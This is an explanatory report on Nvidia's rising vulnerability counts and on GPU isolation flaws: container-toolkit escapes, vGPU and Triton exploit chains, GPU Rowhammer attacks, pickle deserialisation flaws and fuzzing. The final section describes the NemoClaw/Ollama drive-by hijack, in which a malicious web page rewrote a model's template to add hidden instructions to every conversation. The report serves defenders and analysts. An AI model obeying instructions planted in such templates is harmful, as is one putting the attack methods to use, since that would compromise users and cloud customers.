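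Prizes draw security researchers to particular products. At Pwn2Own, the contest run by TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), competitors win money by demonstrating attacks that use previously unknown flaws. The Berlin contest added an AI category in 2025, and two of the category's six targets were Nvidia products: the Triton inference server and the Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs. Competitors revealed 28 new flaws across the contest, seven of them in the AI category.

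Nvidia's public acknowledgements mention ZDI for 24 flaws with CVE numbers from 2025 or 2026, but for none with numbers from 2022 to 2024. Nvidia credits Peter Girnus, the lead author of TrendAI's count of AI vulnerabilities, for seven of the 24. The change shows that ZDI, a major buyer of flaws, began handling flaws in Nvidia's products just as the count began to rise. It doesn't prove that ZDI caused people to find more flaws, since some might have reported the same ones directly to Nvidia.

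A few active researchers can also raise a vendor's total. Nvidia credits Navtej Kathuria with 29 flaws numbered in 2026, including 13 of the 14 in the Infrastructure Controller, and Faisal Tameesh with another 24, one of them a shared credit. Together they found 53, equal to about an eighth of the Nvidia flaws that stack.watch had counted for the year by mid-November. If both had spent the year on another company's software, Nvidia's count would probably have been noticeably lower, even with the same code.

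Nvidia's own staff also add to the number of reported flaws. Nvidia credits its Offensive Security Research team with 20 flaws numbered in 2022, 13 in 2023 and 14 in 2025. The 2022 and 2023 figures are large compared with the 43 and 28 Nvidia flaws that stack.watch lists for those years. A company that looks harder for its own flaws and publishes them will seem less secure in a ranking by number of records.

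AI now helps find flaws, although its contribution is hard to measure. Nvidia's credits for CVE-2025-33250 include Atuin, an automated discovery engine, and researchers at Tencent. Nvidia also thanks an AI agent from the security company Wiz, but gives no CVE number. These credits show only the minimum contribution from AI, because a person who finds a flaw with an AI tool can report it under their own name.

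AI may change which kinds of flaws people find as well as how many. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports a Google analysis in which flaws discovered by AI were more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run code on a machine over a network. This description fits flaws in Nvidia's agent and storage software better than flaws in its driver, which usually require an attacker to have access to the machine first. However, remote exploitability is only weak evidence that AI found a particular flaw, since people found such flaws long before they had AI tools.

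### From 15 driver flaws in May to 114 in September

The number of flaws Nvidia reported changed most sharply between two driver bulletins in 2026. The 19 May bulletin listed 15 flaws according to Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) and 14 according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The 30 September bulletin listed 114.

| | 19 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
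|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 14 or 15 | 114 |
| In the driver | | 98 |
| In vGPU software | | 16 |
| Highest score | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| High or critical | Most | 77 |
| Outside finder named | At least 6 | 35 |
| Nvidia employee named | | 6 |
| No finder named | Up to 9 | 73 |

Nvidia rated most of the new flaws as high severity. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) lists 63 of the 98 driver flaws as high and 35 as medium. HardverFokusz.hu gives 76 high, 37 medium and one critical for the whole bulletin, so 13 of the 16 vGPU flaws were high and one, CVE-2026-47574, was critical.

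The number of reported flaws rose about eightfold between the two bulletins, which covered the same products and were 134 days apart. Neither the amount of code nor the density of flaws in existing code changes that fast. The likely causes are more searching, a larger share of findings published, or a different way of dividing findings into records. Nvidia may also have held some fixes for one large release.

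Nvidia's acknowledgements partly show who found the flaws. They aren't grouped by bulletin, but one block of 41 CVE numbers is in the same range as the critical September flaw and almost certainly belongs to that release. Nvidia credits outside finders for 35 of these flaws and Maxime Villard of its product security team for six. The other 73 flaws in the release have no named finder.

Outside researchers therefore account for part of the increase. They were credited with more than twice as many flaws in September as the whole May bulletin contained. But flaws without a named finder increased even more, from at most nine to 73. Nvidia's own engineers are the most likely finders of many of these, perhaps through an organised review of the driver, though some may have come from people who wanted no credit.

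Neither Security NEXT nor HardverFokusz.hu gives a cause for the jump in reported flaws. Nvidia's credits for 41 of the flaws list people rather than methods, and none mentions an AI tool. AI could still have found many of the flaws, since a company with Nvidia's resources would be expected to use such tools on its own code. That would plausibly explain the jump, but the published evidence does not establish it.

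Nvidia's credits suggest that many flaws remained undiscovered. Only three of the 41 flaws are credited to more than one separate finder, and two of those have three. If researchers had found nearly all the flaws they could reach, they would often report the same ones. This inference is rough, because people search different parts of the driver and Nvidia may not credit everyone who reports a duplicate.

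Much of the software industry saw a similar surge. Security NEXT also reported that a monthly Microsoft update fixed more than 1,000 flaws and that Google fixed 327 in version 152 of its Chrome browser in August. Chrome version 154 had 108 security fixes in September, so one very large release does not necessarily mean later ones will be as large.

At its pace up to mid-September, the CVE catalogue would gain about 95,000 records in 2026, twice the 2025 total in TrendAI's dataset. The stack.watch count up to mid-November implies about 475 Nvidia flaws for the year, 2.7 times the 2025 figure. On this rough comparison, Nvidia's growth factor was about 1.4 times the catalogue's, but most of its growth was in line with the general rise.

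### What AMD, Intel, Arm and the cloud companies publish

Nvidia writes the public records for its own flaws, so it influences what is published and how many records there are. The CVE rules require separate numbers for flaws that a vendor can fix independently, but deciding whether three similar errors in one function are one flaw or three takes judgment. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, shows a quality grade of C (65 out of 100) for Nvidia's records, based on 326 records over 180 days. The grade does not measure the security of Nvidia's products.

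Researchers can limit this influence by publishing on their own. Paganini (2026) reported in *Chaotic Eclipse Released A PoC For NVIDIA GreenSection Memory Corruption Zero-Day* that in September 2026 someone using the name Chaotic Eclipse released exploit code for a memory-corruption flaw in Nvidia software. Paganini calls it a "zero-day", which means a flaw that becomes public or is attacked before the vendor has a fix.

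AMD, Intel and Arm also issue CVE numbers for their own products, but totals by company are hard to compare. On the Tuesday that Arghire described, AMD announced one GPU driver flaw, Arm nine GPU flaws and Nvidia two flaws in Triton, while Intel had no new advisories. The order could easily be different on another day, because each company releases its findings in batches. Intel, for instance, publishes most of its advisories once a quarter.

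The way companies distribute their Linux drivers creates a larger distortion. Nvidia supplies its driver separately, so flaws in it appear under Nvidia's name. AMD and Intel develop theirs inside the Linux kernel. The kernel project has been a CNA since February 2024, and it assigns a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might affect security. Many flaws in AMD's and Intel's GPU drivers are therefore listed as Linux flaws, and a search by chip company will miss them.

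This could also explain part of TrendAI's GPU category, most of which can't be Nvidia's. AMD's Linux driver is called "amdgpu", so a keyword search for "GPU" could easily pick up flaws in that driver. The category's large count for 2024, the year the kernel project began issuing CVE numbers, is consistent with this.

Unlike Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPU chips and Amazon's Trainium chips reach customers mainly through the supplier's own cloud, where the supplier controls the machines. Google and Amazon can therefore fix many flaws without issuing a CVE number, which is also how Nvidia normally handles flaws in its own cloud service. Google said in 2024 that it would assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud, which leaves out the less serious ones.

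Cloud customers install some of the software for cloud companies' own chips. Amazon's Neuron driver, for example, runs in the kernel of the customer's virtual machine, so customers have to update it, and a public record of its flaws is useful to them. But the firmware and management systems underneath can change without their knowledge. A low count of published flaws for a cloud company's chips may mean that the chips have few flaws, that few outsiders can examine them, or that the company fixes flaws without publishing them. Buyers comparing suppliers can at least check Nvidia's long list of published flaws.

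### What a high count says about code quality

A count of published flaws gives the minimum number that a vendor's software has contained. Nvidia's September bulletin shows that its released software had at least 114 flaws, regardless of why people found them, but not how many remain. Fixing those flaws improves the driver, so a vendor's code can become safer in the year when the CVE catalogue lists the most flaws for it.

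Comparing the quality of two vendors' code requires searching both equally thoroughly. An auditor could give equally skilled teams the same time and tools to examine comparable parts of Nvidia's and AMD's drivers, then count the serious flaws by the same rule. CVE totals come from searches that differ widely in effort, and dividing the totals by sales or lines of code doesn't correct for that.

Individual flaws can reveal more than the total count. In 2026, Nvidia disclosed SQL injection flaws in its Infrastructure Controller and NeMo Agent Toolkit within about two months. It also disclosed missing authentication in those two products and AIStore within about nine weeks. Security reviewers have looked for these mistakes for decades, and finding them doesn't require deep knowledge of GPUs. The same mistakes recurred in separate products, which is a reason to question how Nvidia reviews its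 newer software before release, even if much of the rise in its total count comes from people looking harder.

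## How a flaw in GPU software can expose other customers

Cloud providers put several customers on one machine because GPUs are expensive and few customers use one all day. If five customers each need a GPU for a fifth of the time, one GPU can in principle serve them all. But a flaw in the software that divides the machine can give one customer access to the others' data.

Wiz, a cloud security company, investigated AI services such as Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. It found that they tend to run different customers' models in containers that share a GPU. Some AI services let customers supply their own containers, so the provider runs code written by strangers.

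Containers share the host's kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can reach all of them. Virtual machines are a stronger barrier because each has its own kernel. A program called the hypervisor runs the virtual machines and separates them. An attacker usually needs a flaw in the hypervisor, or in the software for a shared device such as a GPU, to get from one virtual machine to another.

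Customers can share the GPU itself in two main ways. With time-slicing, they take turns using it, often for a quarter of a second each, and their data can be side by side in the same memory chips. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature instead gives each customer a fixed part of the GPU's memory and processing units.

### Containers and the Nvidia Container Toolkit

An ordinary container can't use a GPU because it has no access to the host's GPU devices or driver libraries. The Nvidia Container Toolkit provides that access. The container's start-up process pauses to run Nvidia's tool on the host with administrator rights, and the tool connects the GPU and its libraries to the container.

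This step is risky because many of the container's restrictions are not yet in force. The tool runs with elevated privileges and has to handle files from the container image, the package from which the container starts. Whoever built the image chose those files, so an attacker may control them.

CVE-2024-0132 was a "time-of-check time-of-use" flaw, in which a program checks something and an attacker changes it before the program uses it. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), an attacker could escape the container, access the host's files and run code on the host. Wiz, which found the flaw, says the attacker could at first only read those files, but could then take full control of the host through its container-management service. The files may include keys to the provider's control systems, which the attacker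 could use to reach customers on other machines.

Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and Nvidia released an incomplete fix on 26 September. Wiz credits Nvidia's security team with noticing that the fix was incomplete, while Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* credits Trend Micro's own researchers. Nvidia fixed the remaining flaw in version 1.17.4 of the toolkit and gave it a separate number, CVE-2025-23359, so one faulty mechanism accounts for two records in the CVE catalogue.

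The next serious flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler and had a severity score of 9.0. A privileged part of the toolkit accepted settings from the container image, and an attacker could use them to make it run their code on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes an attack that built the malicious image from a file of only three lines. Wiz reported the flaw through the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May 2025, and Nvidia announced it in July.

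An attacker can exploit either flaw through a malicious container image, without having to reach the host over the internet. On a service that accepts customers' containers, the attacker can sign up and submit the image. Elsewhere, they could trick a developer into running it or tamper with a collection of images that a company already uses.

Systems that used the Container Device Interface, a newer way of giving containers access to devices, were safe from CVE-2024-0132, but those with toolkit versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable to CVE-2025-23266. Google's gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the kernel, did not fully stop CVE-2024-0132. Wiz could still bring the host's files into the container, although the last step to full control needed changes on some versions of Linux.

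### The estimates of 35% and 37%

Wiz estimated that CVE-2025-23266 affected 37% of cloud environments (The Hacker News, 2025). Apostol (2024) reported that CVE-2024-0132, an Nvidia container vulnerability that allows complete host takeover, affected 35%.

Wiz does not explain in its technical accounts of the flaws how it made these estimates. It sells software that searches customers' cloud accounts for vulnerable programs, so the percentages are probably the share of its customers' environments in which it found a vulnerable copy of the toolkit.

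If so, they show how common the toolkit was among Wiz's customers, who are not a random sample of cloud users. An environment would count even if it had only one vulnerable machine, and even if its owner ran only trusted containers and had no other customers to expose. The share of environments in which one customer could have attacked another was probably much smaller than 37%.

In tests, Wiz found that CVE-2024-0132 was exploitable at several cloud providers. In some cases, an attacker could use it to take complete control of a cluster (a group of machines managed together) that many customers shared.

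### Virtual machines and the vGPU manager

When virtual machines share a GPU through Nvidia's vGPU software, the Virtual GPU Manager processes requests from every virtual machine, including any that an attacker controls. An attacker who can make the manager run their code has broken the isolation between virtual machines without attacking the rest of the hypervisor.

Nvidia has repeatedly fixed flaws of this kind. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) describes one in which a malicious guest could make the manager write past the end of a reserved area of memory and possibly run code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* describes a use-after-free flaw in the same manager whose possible results include code execution.

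The most severe recent case is CVE-2026-47574, the critical flaw in Nvidia's September 2026 bulletin. HardverFokusz.hu reports that the flaw is in the Linux version of the manager and has a score of 9.9.

Few combinations of judgements produce a score of 9.9 under CVSS version 3.1. A "local" attack can score at most 9.3, and an attack whose damage stays within the flawed component at most 9.8. If Nvidia used version 3.1, as it did in another bulletin that month, it must have judged that an attacker could easily exploit the flaw over a network without a victim's help, and that the damage could spread beyond the manager. CVE-2026-24187, the driver flaw that scored 8.8, would also have scored 9.9 if Nvidia had classed the attack as "network" instead of "local".

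The flaw probably scored 9.9 because a customer in one virtual machine could use it to take over the host and then the neighbouring virtual machines. This is an inference from the score and the manager's job of serving guests, but it is hard to see what else would justify so high a score.

### The breach at NHN Cloud

In late 2026, attackers used Nvidia driver flaws to break into NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) dates the first recorded attempt to 29 November and the company's public notice to 6 December. The attackers entered containers in the Gwangju region. NHN Cloud later found malware and signs that some customers' virtual servers on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses.

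The site is South Korea's National AI Data Center, which serves about 200 institutions and commercial clients (Faisal, 2026, *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center*). NHN Cloud as a whole has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea, and has not said how many the attack affected.

KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* points out that NHN Cloud has not disclosed which driver flaw the attackers used. It is also unclear how they got from the containers to the hypervisors. ThreatRoundup reports that NHN Cloud shut off access to a compromised management tool and revoked privileges it believed had leaked. The attackers may therefore have used stolen credentials to reach the hypervisors, rather than another flaw in Nvidia's software. Wiz warned in 2024 that an attacker could similarly use secrets stored on a host to attack a provider's control systems.

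Reports differ on whether data was stolen. *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026) mentions only malware in its headline, but in the page's social media summary, the company says that no data was stolen. ThreatRoundup reports that NHN Cloud had not confirmed that personal data had left its systems. This more cautious version is safer because the company was still investigating.

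### Inference servers

Anyone who can send requests to an inference server may be able to exploit a flaw in it, even without renting space on the machine.

In August 2025, Wiz published a chain of three flaws in the part of Nvidia's Triton inference server that runs models written in Python (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334). One flaw caused an error message to reveal the internal name of a memory area that Triton used for its own work. With that name, an attacker could get Triton to treat the area as the attacker's own, then read and alter its contents. By using the full chain, the attacker could run code on the server without logging in.

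None of the three flaws had a critical score. The leaked name made the other flaws much more useful to an attacker, even though it looked like a minor disclosure. A company that ranked its repairs by individual scores could have left the whole chain open too long.

An intruder who controls an inference server can copy its models, which may be a company's most valuable property. The intruder can also read users' questions, which may contain medical or business secrets, and change the answers. Altered answers could be hard to notice because users expect a language model's responses to vary.

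CVE-2026-24207, a flaw in Triton, let attackers bypass authentication, the check on who is making a request. At the least, an intruder could use models that should have required a login. If the operator allowed remote management, the intruder could also unload or replace models.

Nvidia announced more flaws in Triton on 8 September 2026. They affected versions up to 26.06, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026).

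Some of these flaws are more urgent for one organisation than for another. Nvidia's May 2026 updates covered both its drivers and Triton. OSG, whose members run shared research computers, considered the Linux driver flaws the most relevant. For a company that uses Triton to answer the public's questions but runs only its own programs, the Triton flaws are probably the most urgent.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

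Attackers can also tamper with data by exploiting a physical weakness in memory chips. Each memory cell stores a bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electric charge, and the cells are arranged in rows. Opening one row many times in quick succession can make charge leak from nearby rows and flip some of their bits. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate GPU, after a decade in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks on ordinary computer memory. The researchers used an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out, with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. This memory has a built-in defence that refreshes rows at risk, but the researchers got around it by spreading their requests over more rows than it could track. They flipped eight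 bits across the four sections of memory they tested.

They then attacked five image-recognition models. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and the attacker arranged for the victim's model to occupy memory with a weak cell. The researchers tried each of four bit flips 50 times per model, moving the model each time so that the flip hit a different weight (one of the numbers that determine the model's behaviour).

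Two of the four flips ruined every model's accuracy. ResNet50's fell from 80.26% to 0.08% with one flip and 0.02% with the other. The test has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score about 0.1%. These are the worst results from 50 attempts, but with one of the flips, eight attempts were enough for an average relative drop in accuracy of more than 99%.

A single bit can do this because the models stored numbers in a 16-bit format similar to scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.1 becomes about 6,554 and swamps the rest of the calculation. The other two flips hit the digits and had almost no effect. Flips in models that used a 32-bit format also did little damage, because none hit the exponent's highest bit.

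The main defence is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory system can detect errors and repair any single flipped bit in a small block of data. This was enough to stop GPUHammer. Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. It also takes up 6.5% of the memory, or about 3 GB on an A6000, and is off by default on such GPUs.

In 2026, researchers went from damaging models to taking over whole computers by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. The attacks that followed *GPUHammer* differ mainly in how many flips they produce and which defences they overcome. The table uses a comparison from *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026).

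| Attack | Bit flips per GB on an A6000 | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined the accuracy of AI models |
| GeForge | 18 | Took over the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Took over the host with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Took over the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Took over the host with ECC on |

The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device can access, so it should limit the damage from a GPU that an attacker controls. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded despite this protection and calls for a review of how far GPU drivers in the kernel trust the GPU.

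GPUThor causes more bit flips than GPUHammer by accessing the rows next to the target much more often than the decoy rows that distract the built-in defence. Lin and colleagues report up to 23,500 times as many flips, but that figure compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer's earlier result on an A6000. On the same model of GPU, the increase was about 7,155-fold.

With so many bit flips, some fall in the same block, and ECC can detect two errors in a block but not repair them. On an A6000 with ECC on, this happened about once an hour and made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The researchers calculate that an attacker could cause about five and a half hours of downtime a day.

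The researchers also took over the host with ECC on, after four days of preparation. One version of the attack worked with the IOMMU on, but it relied on a rare triple error that ECC wrongly treated as a single error. They found only one such error in the four sections of memory they tested. The other version needed the IOMMU off. Both versions assumed that one customer had the GPU to itself, so they show a program gaining control of its host rather than one customer directly altering another's model.

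GPUThor produced no flips on the newer GDDR6 GPUs the researchers tested, or on those with GDDR6X or high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia uses HBM in the A100 and H100, which are common in AI data centres. This is reassuring for operators of those GPUs, but the researchers may just not have found the right pattern yet. Attacks went from eight flips on the A6000 to more than 100,000 per gigabyte in about 14 months.

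Nvidia can't fix a Rowhammer weakness with a software patch alone, because the weakness is in the physical memory cells of chips that customers already own. A driver update could slow an attacker down by making the location of data less predictable, but the cells would remain vulnerable. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row is opened, both of which would mostly require new hardware.

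### Server management controllers

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer with its own processor and network connection. Administrators use it to restart the server or reinstall its operating system remotely, even when the main system is off. An attacker who alters the controller's firmware can keep control of the server after the provider erases the disks and reinstalls the operating system.

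This matters even if only one customer uses a server at a time. In 2019, the firmware security company Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the controller's firmware and gave the server back. When it got the same machine again, the change was still there. A hostile customer could have left a malicious change for the next one. In response, IBM began reinstalling all such firmware between customers.

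Providers also need software to prepare and reassign these servers, and that software can have flaws. Nvidia's Infrastructure Controller is one example. Security NEXT reported that every version up to 1.9 had fixed login credentials in its code. An attacker who gained control of such a system might reach many customers' servers, even though each customer has a separate machine.

### What each form of isolation would have stopped

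If each customer has a separate machine, most of these attacks cannot reach other customers. This is also the most expensive option, because no one else can use the GPU when the customer is idle.

A cheaper option is to put each container in its own virtual machine, as the open-source project Kata Containers does. An attacker who escapes from the container then controls only a virtual machine that contains their own work. Wiz says that containers alone are not enough and recommends at least one strong barrier such as this. The protection is weaker if the virtual machines share a GPU through vGPU software, because an attacker might reach the others through the software's manager. Giving each virtual machine a whole GPU avoids that problem but loses much of the saving from sharing.

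GPU confidential computing, which Nvidia introduced with the H100, is meant to protect customers even from the host. The main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and the virtual machine encrypts the data it exchanges with the GPU. Before sending any secrets, the customer can request an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the chips and firmware in use. Each protected virtual machine usually has one or more whole GPUs to itself.

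The table shows whether each method would have stopped an attacker from reaching another customer's data. Several entries are inferences from how the methods work, because nobody has tested every combination.

| Flaw | Separate machine for each customer | Virtual machine around each container | GPU confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container Toolkit flaws | Yes, unless the host holds keys to other systems | Yes, with the toolkit inside the virtual machine | Yes, if the victim uses it |
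| CVE-2026-47574 (vGPU manager) | Yes | Only without vGPU sharing | Probably, if the victim uses it |
| Triton flaws | No | No | No |
| GPUHammer | Yes | Only with separate GPUs or MIG partitions | Yes |
| Altered controller firmware | Not if it survives between customers | Usually, since guests can't normally reach the controller | Partly |

None of the methods stops the Triton attacks, because the intruder enters through the service the customer offers. If each customer has their own Triton server, isolation can still confine the damage to one customer. But if a provider answers many customers' requests through the same server, all their data is at risk. Confidential computing doesn't help here, since Triton has to decrypt the data to process it.

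It also cannot keep a service running, because attackers who control the host can switch off a protected virtual machine even if they cannot read its data.

Researchers with physical access to a server have also defeated confidential computing. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Their device, built for less than $1,000, sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, and the team used these repetitions to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD systems.

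With those keys, they could forge attestations, including those that customers rely on when using Nvidia's GPUs. A dishonest provider could use a forged attestation to claim that a customer's model was running under protection when it was not. The GPU's protection depends on the main processor's, so the attack worked without breaking the GPU itself.

Another customer who rents space over the internet can't install such a device, so TEE.fail leaves most of the protection against other customers intact. But it weakens the promise that customers need not trust the provider or the people who work in its data centres.

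## How shared code carries the same flaw across different vendors

Counting flaws by vendor can make one mistake look like several unrelated ones. Developers of AI software often copy code from one another's open-source projects. If the copied code is faulty, the same flaw can appear in several companies' products, under different CVE numbers or none.

### ShadowMQ: six projects, four CVE records

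In November 2025, Oligo Security described a flaw it calls ShadowMQ, which it had found in six projects for running trained models, including Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM.

An inference server often spreads its work over several programs or machines, which have to exchange data. These projects exchanged it using ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and rebuilds the object inside it using pickle, a Python data format that can also run code. The servers didn't check who had sent the message, so an attacker who could reach a server over the network could run code on it without logging in, as with the Triton flaws.

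The table gives the position in November 2025. It combines Oligo's account with severity scores from The Hacker News (2025) and BeyondMachines.

| Project | CVE record | Severity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | 6.3 or 9.3 | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | 8.0 | Made a newer, safe engine the default, May 2025 |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | 8.8 or 9.3 | Added a check on each message, May 2025 |
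| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | | Replaced pickle with msgpack, June 2025 |
| SGLang | None | | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None | | No fix |

The evidence of copying is clearest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. For TensorRT-LLM, Oligo Security reports a nearly identical pattern but does not identify a file that Nvidia copied. Nvidia's developers may have copied the code or chosen the same convenient function independently.

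Oligo found the flaw in Meta's code first. The Hacker News describes Meta's flaw as the root cause, but the order of discovery doesn't prove that Meta's developers were the first to write it.

A count by vendor would show one flaw each for Meta, vLLM, Nvidia and Modular, with no sign that they were related. It would show none for SGLang and Sarathi-Serve, the two projects that had not properly fixed the shared flaw. A component list would probably not reveal the connection either, because these lists usually name whole packages, not files copied from them.

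The fixes also differ in strength. JSON and msgpack can only describe data, so switching to them removes the danger. Nvidia instead added a code to each message, computed with a secret key, and the server rejects messages without a valid code. An attacker who obtained the key could presumably still send a harmful message. BeyondMachines considers vLLM's fix incomplete because the fix changed which engine runs by default.

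Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of them clearly on working inference servers. It searched for the greeting that ZeroMQ sends at the start of any connection, so the total includes programs unrelated to AI or pickle, not just vulnerable servers.

A company can also fix its own product and still depend on another project's unfixed copy of the same code. According to SGLang, its adopters include Nvidia, AMD, xAI and several large cloud companies.

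### Why loading data can run code

Serialisation converts an object into a sequence of bytes so that software can save it or send it to another program. Deserialisation turns the bytes back into an object. It is unsafe if the bytes come from an untrusted source and can make the program do more than rebuild data.

Pickle has this problem because its files are lists of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. These instructions can make Python call a function with particular arguments. An attacker can choose a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it while loading the file. The attacker's code has therefore already run by the time anyone can inspect the finished object.

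Developers keep using pickle because it comes with Python and can handle complicated objects in a single line of code. With JSON, they have to decide how to convert each type of object. Oligo Security adds that documentation rarely warns about such functions, and that AI coding tools repeat the unsafe examples they learned from.

AI developers also routinely load files from strangers, because they download models that other people have trained. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle. Newer versions of PyTorch restrict what a model file can do by default, and the safetensors format stores a model's numbers without any instructions to run. But older files remain in use, and developers can still turn off PyTorch's restriction.

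### GPU-Fuzz and errors in separately written code

Different teams can also make similar mistakes without copying from one another. In *GPU-Fuzz*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a fuzzer to look for memory errors in the AI frameworks PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle. A fuzzer is a program that generates many unusual inputs and checks for failures.

GPU-Fuzz tests operators, the basic calculations that make up a neural network. One example is convolution, which slides a small grid of numbers across an image. Its settings have to fit together according to this formula:

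*output size = (input size + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1*

P is the padding added at each edge, K is the width of the grid, D is the spacing between the grid's points, and S is the number of positions the grid moves at each step. With an input size of 128, P = 1, K = 5, D = 1 and S = 1, the output size is 126.

Two of the researchers wrote 45 such rules for 13 operators in about a month. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of rules, then produced valid settings. After each solution, GPU-Fuzz added a rule excluding a value it had already used, pushing the solver towards combinations that developers were unlikely to have tested. It ran the same settings in all three frameworks on an Nvidia H100 while an Nvidia tool checked for invalid memory access.

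The researchers found 13 previously unknown bugs: seven in PyTorch, four in PaddlePaddle and two in TensorFlow. Only seven were invalid memory accesses, six in PyTorch and one in TensorFlow. Five of the six in PyTorch were silent, so a user could get wrong results without an error message. The other six bugs included number overflows and invalid settings that caused visible failures.

In one PyTorch bug, the software stored its count of a task's elements in 32 bits, which was too few. It then used the wrong count to plan the GPU's work, and the GPU wrote outside the memory reserved for the task. Similar errors in dividing up work or checking boundaries occurred across the frameworks. Six of the 13 bugs were in transposed convolution, an operator that usually enlarges its input. The researchers report no evidence of copying, so the frameworks most likely share these errors because the arithmetic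 is hard to get right.

One of the bugs listed under PyTorch may be Nvidia's. Li and colleagues traced it to cuSPARSE, Nvidia's library for calculations with matrices that are mostly zeros, but it was the only one of the 13 bugs that the developers had not yet confirmed. If the flaw is in cuSPARSE, other programs that use the same routine could have the same problem.

In four-hour tests on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz found an average of 26 memory errors, while NNSmith, an earlier fuzzer, found none. The researchers list only six distinct memory errors in PyTorch, so the 26 probably include repeats. They did not demonstrate an attack using any of the bugs. An attacker would need some control over an operator's settings, perhaps through a malicious model or a service that runs customers' models.

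### What developers report

Li and colleagues reported the bugs through the frameworks' public code repositories. Many security problems become public this way and may never get a CVE number.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) collected 2.2 million discussions from GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only about 1% contained obvious security terms such as "vulnerability" or "CVE", but a language model trained to recognise security discussions identified 312,868, or 14%. This total is approximate because the researchers tested the model on only 100 posts, 18 of them about security. The paper also defines security broadly, including accidents that make a system unreliable. It found that the number of security issues was growing much faster than the number of CVE records.

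The researchers read a sample of 753 posts and identified 32 types of problem and 24 types of solution. Incompatible dependencies (packages that a program needs in order to work) and unsafe deserialisation were among the most frequent problems. Incompatibility can become a security problem if, for example, a project works only with an old version of a framework and so can't use the repaired one.

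Problems with models and data, such as harmful output or leaks of private information, often had no concrete solution, and the few available fixes were often indirect. This is plausible because a developer can replace a faulty package but usually can't find and remove the part of a model that causes a leak.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that developers often solved a problem in one part of a system by changing another. Nvidia took a similar approach in August 2026 to CVE-2026-65105, a flaw in NemoClaw. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* reports that Nvidia had released NemoClaw in March as a safer way to run AI agents.

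NemoClaw can run an agent's model on the user's own computer through Ollama, an open-source model server that Nvidia didn't develop. Ollama doesn't require a password, but by default it accepts connections only from the same computer and checks the address in each web request. NemoClaw keeps the agent in a container that can't use this default connection, so Nvidia's set-up made Ollama accept connections from any network. In that mode, Ollama skips the address check.

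*Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) showed that an attacker could take control of Ollama if the user visited a malicious web page. The page's domain name first led to the attacker's server and then to the user's computer, which tricked the browser into passing the page's commands to Ollama. The researchers used these commands to change the template that arranges messages for the model. The changed template added hidden instructions to every later conversation, even when the agent supplied its own instructions.

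Nvidia patched the flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* lists its severity score as 8.1 and says no real attacks were known when the researchers disclosed it. The score seems too low, because the rating shown in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* lists the impact on integrity (the attacker's ability to alter data) as "none", although the researchers had altered the model's template. Rating that impact "high" would raise the score to 8.8.

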